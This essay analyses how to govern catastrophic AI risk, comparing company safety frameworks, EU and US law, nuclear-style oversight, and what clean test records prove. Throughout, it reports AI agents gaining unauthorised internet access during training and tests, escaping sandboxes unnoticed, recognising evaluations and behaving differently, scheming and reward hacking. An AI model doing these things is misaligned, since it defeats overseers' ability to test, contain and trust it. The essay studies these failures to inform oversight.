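On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. They include several practices that worked elsewhere. The compact will resemble the ozone treaty more than the Paris Agreement if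 countries lose something by staying out or breaking it.

### Companies' own rules

The large developers wrote safety policies before any law required them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The people who oversee this process all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

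Companies can also change these policies when they become inconvenient, and nobody outside the company has to agree. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because it saw little point in stopping while competitors continued. OpenAI was rewriting its own policy in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A rewrite can be an improvement, since much of OpenAI's policy dated from 2023.

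OpenAI did stop some work that summer. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. The company halted one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded automatic monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system raises its most serious alarm and staff cannot rule out a mistake within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

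According to Axios, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that made OpenAI pause. This argument is weaker because an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access that summer.

OpenAI's new arrangements were soon tested. On September 20 an agent in training found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, that was far over the 30-minute limit. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

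In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current system. Training now runs without an internet connection, and a central control room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control room fails. This is good engineering, but the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide to give the order, which was apparently the slow part in September.

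The same document calls for a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public. Staff use is already a large step because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Any employee can propose publishing an account of an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Norwegian oil companies, by contrast, must report large leaks.

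OpenAI also wants to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be in place before any frontier trial-and-error training run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to predict how new abilities will emerge. The proposal lacks an outsider who can reject the safety case, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive can for offshore installations. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the July breach. That is a promising start, but private groups cannot demand evidence or stop a training run.

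### A limit on how capable AI becomes

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as part of keeping people in control. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, much as the United States loosened its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments showed that the danger was smaller than first thought.

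Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always found ten possible next words equally likely would score 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to compute and comparable between companies that use the same text, but it is a poor guide to danger on its own because training by trial and error can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

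*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal also omits where the first limit would be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke it. The ozone treaty had numerical limits, atmospheric measurements and trade restrictions, and the NRC backs peer inspection of American nuclear plants. OpenAI partly accepts this point, since it argues that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

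OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen public testing of models before release. But in June it said government access of the kind it had just accepted should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). These positions are compatible if OpenAI objects to case-by-case decisions and would accept public rules. The proposed limits would better test whether this is OpenAI's position if they named an outside checker.

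### Precautionary Europe and permissive America

| | European Union | California | US federal government | OpenAI's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | Developers document risks; officials must justify a recall | Developers publish a framework and follow it | Developers must satisfy officials, on unknown criteria | Teams must show that a model and its safeguards are ready |
| Who checks | AI Office and outside evaluators | No official before release | National security agencies, with a classified test | Internal advisers and a board committee |
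| What triggers a stop | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | Nothing in the law | No published trigger | A failed review or an unresolved alarm |
| What developers must report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No general duty | Staff can propose publication |
| Who can compel | The Commission, through fines and recalls | The attorney general, through fines | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Company leaders |

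Europe's written AI law is clearly more precautionary than America's. But in June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market, while Europe had only threatened such action by the autumn. Hammitt and colleagues' method scores announced standards, so it would rate Europe as more precautionary for its stricter rules and miss the American action.

The June action is still weak evidence of American precaution, because it came after the models were public and the government has not published the standard it applied. Morag-Levine's distinction between acting early and having permission to act fits the case better. European officials have a law that lets them respond to a systemic risk before anyone is hurt, while American officials had to use a law written for exports.

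California could fine developers from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could, and New York then copied most of California's approach. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government was trying to remove rules that states had just adopted. Companies have begun to combine their compliance with the California and EU rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a single document meant to satisfy both.

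California's law is arguably stricter than Europe's on unreleased models, which were the source of the July breach. Europe's law is strongest after a company puts a model on the market, but the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further by making development itself a trigger for its requirements and relying on yearly outside audits, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's framework covers the models it has released, but it covers those used internally only "in some cases".

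## Whether these habits would work for catastrophic AI risk

Researchers were borrowing from nuclear history for AI before any of these laws took effect. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They cover the first years of atomic weapons, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. The proposals for domestic rules include many of the habits that helped elsewhere: a requirement that developers show risks stay below a limit fixed in advance, a single regulator with technical expertise, nuclear-style liability, and near-miss reporting.

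Critics object that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even when a policy doesn't transfer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors uranium and plutonium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. After working out why a similar agency would struggle with AI, several researchers concluded that governments should instead track advanced chips, which are physical and come from a few suppliers. Nuclear history also widens the range of policies that people take seriously. For example, American officials in the 1940s proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

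Hatz is right that people can learn from a failed analogy, but they have to notice that it fails before they copy the policy. The review also can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because it includes only works written to draw lessons from it.

### How AI differs from the older hazards

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so regulators have no accident record to learn from, but they now have some near misses. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company found a fourth incident in August while preparing records for the research group METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481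 million records found nothing else as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident too, in which agents it was testing took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. This experience offers useful lessons about containment but much weaker evidence about other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

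There is also no accepted model of how an AI catastrophe would happen. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has to rely on verbal arguments. It describes severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has aims its developer did not intend, as "very unlikely". It describes other outcomes as "somewhat unlikely", which could mean 10% or 40%. If a disaster required two independent "somewhat unlikely" events, its probability could be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

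AI also changes much faster than reactors or airliners. In AISI's tests of maths without written-out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. If Downer is right that airliners are safe because their designs change slowly, AI companies are least likely to adopt the aviation habit that matters most.

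Few companies can build frontier models, which should help regulators. They could station inspectors at every company, which they could never do at 12,000 chemical sites. But companies that share suppliers can also share failures, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The number of companies may also grow. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

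Rivalry between states is a harder problem. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. According to one study in Hatz's review, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In another study's model of a technology race, safety work can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A country can adopt near-miss reporting or independent inspection on its own with little disadvantage, but rivals could use a long pause to catch up.

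### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

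In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It did not necessarily conclude that it was, or behave differently as a result. In its own audits, Anthropic used a stricter measure and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe.

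AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

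The evidence conflicts on how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. This suggests tests can make models look safer than they are.

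But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six of the OpenAI models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score, with correct and wrong descriptions moving the score in opposite directions. These tests covered how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, so the results may not apply to deliberate deception. For now, regulators can't assume that test scores understate how safe a model is.

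### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs a model through 30,000 tests and sees no catastrophic failures. The 3/N rule puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at one in 10,000 per run, so a model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. The limit also depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens if each one fails on its own.

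| Assumption | How it might fail | Upper limit after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All of them hold | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Testers notice every failure | Monitors catch only half | 1 in 5,000 |
| The model behaves as it would in real use | It does so only in the 4% of runs where it doesn't suspect a test | 1 in 400 |
| Runs are independent | There are only 300 scenarios, and all 100 runs of each turn out the same way | 1 in 100 |
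| The model stays the same | The company retrains it | None until someone tests the new version |

If $q$ is the share of runs in which the model behaves naturally and $d$ is the share of failures that testers notice, the limit becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{N \times q \times d}$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the tests stop providing information, however many there are. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real runs. Repeating the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely.

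The rule also assumes that real use resembles random testing, which is wrong for misuse. Suppose one phrasing in a million defeats a safeguard. There is a 97% chance that 30,000 random tests will miss it, but an attacker who tries a million phrasings has a 63% chance of finding it.

Even choosing what to count is hard. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. If we count all four incidents against the 481 million records in the wider search, the rate is one in 120 million. The second rate looks far more reassuring mainly because most of those records came from models that had no chance to do the same thing.

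Testers can run an AI model thousands of times in deliberately harsher conditions than it is likely to meet in use. This is a large advantage over nuclear power, where nobody can put 30,000 reactors through an accident. If the model behaves safely in the harsher conditions, that is good evidence that it will behave safely in milder ones, provided that it didn't behave better because it detected the test.

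### Requiring proof of safety first

Some researchers want developers to prove that a model is safe before they train or release it. The best argument for this is that delay would do little harm compared with an irreversible disaster. By Wiener's figures, the lives of everyone alive in 2005 were worth $42 quadrillion, so halving a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction would be worth $21 trillion. A year's delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile unless it cost the world more than that. But nobody knows whether a year's delay would halve the risk.

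Some developers partly agree about the danger. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). The 2026 incidents also support acting before release, because they happened while companies and government testers were still studying the models.

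The main objection is that no developer could meet the standard, because testing cannot show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. A rule that demanded such proof would amount to a ban or encourage the kind of paper safety case that failed on the Nimrod.

A more practical version would require developers to prove that a model is contained during training and testing, much as the Asilomar scientists matched laboratory safeguards to the estimated hazard. An inspector can check whether a test environment has an internet connection, and that check could have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The approach works less well after release, when customers want the model connected to their email and files.

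### Adaptive rules and resilience

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that officials review and update as they learn. Its best argument is that regulators know least when a technology is new, so any fixed rule is likely to be wrong. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA support this, since they were too strict at first and NIH loosened them as the evidence came in.

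The paper treats extreme outcomes separately. It recommends that officials specify them in advance and use scenarios to make them easier to imagine. It also warns that a technology or its operators may react to regulation, for example by getting around it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it. An AI system that recognizes when it is being tested is arguably an unusually literal case of a technology reacting to regulation.

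Adaptive regulation seems the best default for AI, but it has to be fast. Even the ozone treaty's four-yearly reviews would be too slow, because frontier AI could change several times between them. Regulators would probably need to agree on triggers beforehand, such as a model passing a particular hacking test, so that stricter rules would apply without new legislation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from disasters and recovering quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, that will take decades to transform the economy. They expect most of the danger to come from how people use AI and want rules for particular high-stakes uses. After automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, for example, regulators added circuit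 breakers that halt trading.

One of their examples also shows why rules for particular uses matter. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital trial could have revealed that problem, which a general test of the software would probably have missed.

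Resilience works even when nobody can estimate the risk. Securing hospital computers helps against both human and AI hackers, and keeping homes away from chemical plants helps whatever causes an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

But the near misses of 2026 count against the view that risk comes mainly from deployment, since the models broke into real systems while companies were still testing them. Circuit breakers also came after a crash that markets survived. Resilience is a good policy for disasters that people can recover from, so it can complement but not replace controls on the most capable models.

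### How much evidence to demand

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill than the SB 53 he signed a year later. He argued that policy should rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also fund much academic research, and scientists study easily measured harms more than others.

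Casper and colleagues also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. The shuttle fleet's 24 earlier flights are still compatible with a rate of almost 12%. The engineers needed to take the warnings about the booster seals seriously rather than wait for more successful launches.

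The paper is less convincing when it compares calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Cigarette companies asked for evidence in order to stall, but others may ask for it in good faith. One of the articles the paper criticises asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, which would hardly include a duty to report incidents.

A sensible rule would require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. Officials should need very little evidence of danger to require disclosure and much more to ban a model. SB 53's disclosure duties roughly follow this rule, and REACH shows that such duties can produce a lot of information.

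### What 24 experts thought in early 2025

Some experts doubted that governments would go any further than this. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study of 24 specialists in AI technology and policy, conducted for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025.

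The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They were not very optimistic about any of the 11 measures, and by the end they were more sceptical that most were feasible. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

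A Delphi study can show what a group of informed people believes and whether discussion changes their minds, but it can't show whether a policy works. Even a random sample of 24 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and panels like this are not random samples. The ratings also covered desirability and feasibility, so an expert who thought mandatory audits would prevent disasters might still have rated them poorly if they thought Congress would never require them.

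Some of the panel's doubts about feasibility now look wrong. By late 2026 Illinois had passed a law relying on outside audits, and both the European Commission and the US government had ways to force a model off the market. The experts were right that states would move before Congress. The new laws are too recent for us to tell whether the experts were right about which measures are desirable.

### Liability and insurance

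Nuclear law already has a liability scheme that AI law could adapt. It requires insurance, pools large losses and makes the operator liable no matter who contributed to the accident. Under a similar rule for AI, victims could claim from the developer without first working out whether the developer, its customer or a testing partner was at fault. All three could plausibly share the blame for an incident like Anthropic's.

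The scheme works only if victims can trace the harm to its source and companies can afford to pay for it. Asbestos victims could trace their illness, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, so developers would have to keep records that investigators could search. If five developers had to fund a $16 billion pool like the American nuclear industry's, each would owe about $3 billion, which would be serious but perhaps bearable, though no pool could cover a pandemic that killed millions.

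Pricing the insurance would be difficult too. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected loss per year is between $10 million and $1 billion. Insurers could start with smaller policies for break-ins, where near misses are beginning to provide data. They would also need to limit how much they could lose at once, because a flaw in one widely used model could lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day.

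### Peer inspection

After the summer of 2026, AI companies may share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident could ruin them all. But they compete much more directly than nuclear operators do and would be reluctant to show a rival their training methods, so independent specialists are a more realistic choice.

OpenAI has begun to try this. Staff from Transluce, a research group, will work at the company for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). They will review its internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. Unlike INPO, Transluce plans to publish some of its findings. This kind of access also partly addresses the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, which Apollo Research (2026) warns could undermine tests that look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

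Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing records for METR, which is a little evidence that outside scrutiny helps. But companies can refuse outside inspections or ignore the results. The Peach Bottom case suggests that inspections of AI companies also need the backing of a regulator with the power to stop training or withdraw a model.

### Numerical risk thresholds

Setting a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe is the hardest of these habits to transfer to AI, because nobody can measure whether a developer has met the limit. A developer could appear to meet a target like aviation's by choosing optimistic assumptions.

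Thresholds for dangerous abilities are more practical than estimates of the chance that a model will cause an epidemic. Testers can measure how much better a novice does at the steps needed to make a pathogen with the model than with only a search engine. Large developers already tie their release decisions to such thresholds, but they define and test them in very different ways, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The paper cites a review that found no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological risks.

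Companies can also move their own thresholds, and Anthropic updated its limits for both biological weapons and AI research in its August report. Some updates will be improvements, because the first attempts were bound to be crude. But a threshold only works as a rule if someone outside the company sets it, chooses the test and decides what happens when a model crosses it. The test also has to measure a model's full capability, since a model that performs worse when it detects a test would appear to be below the threshold.
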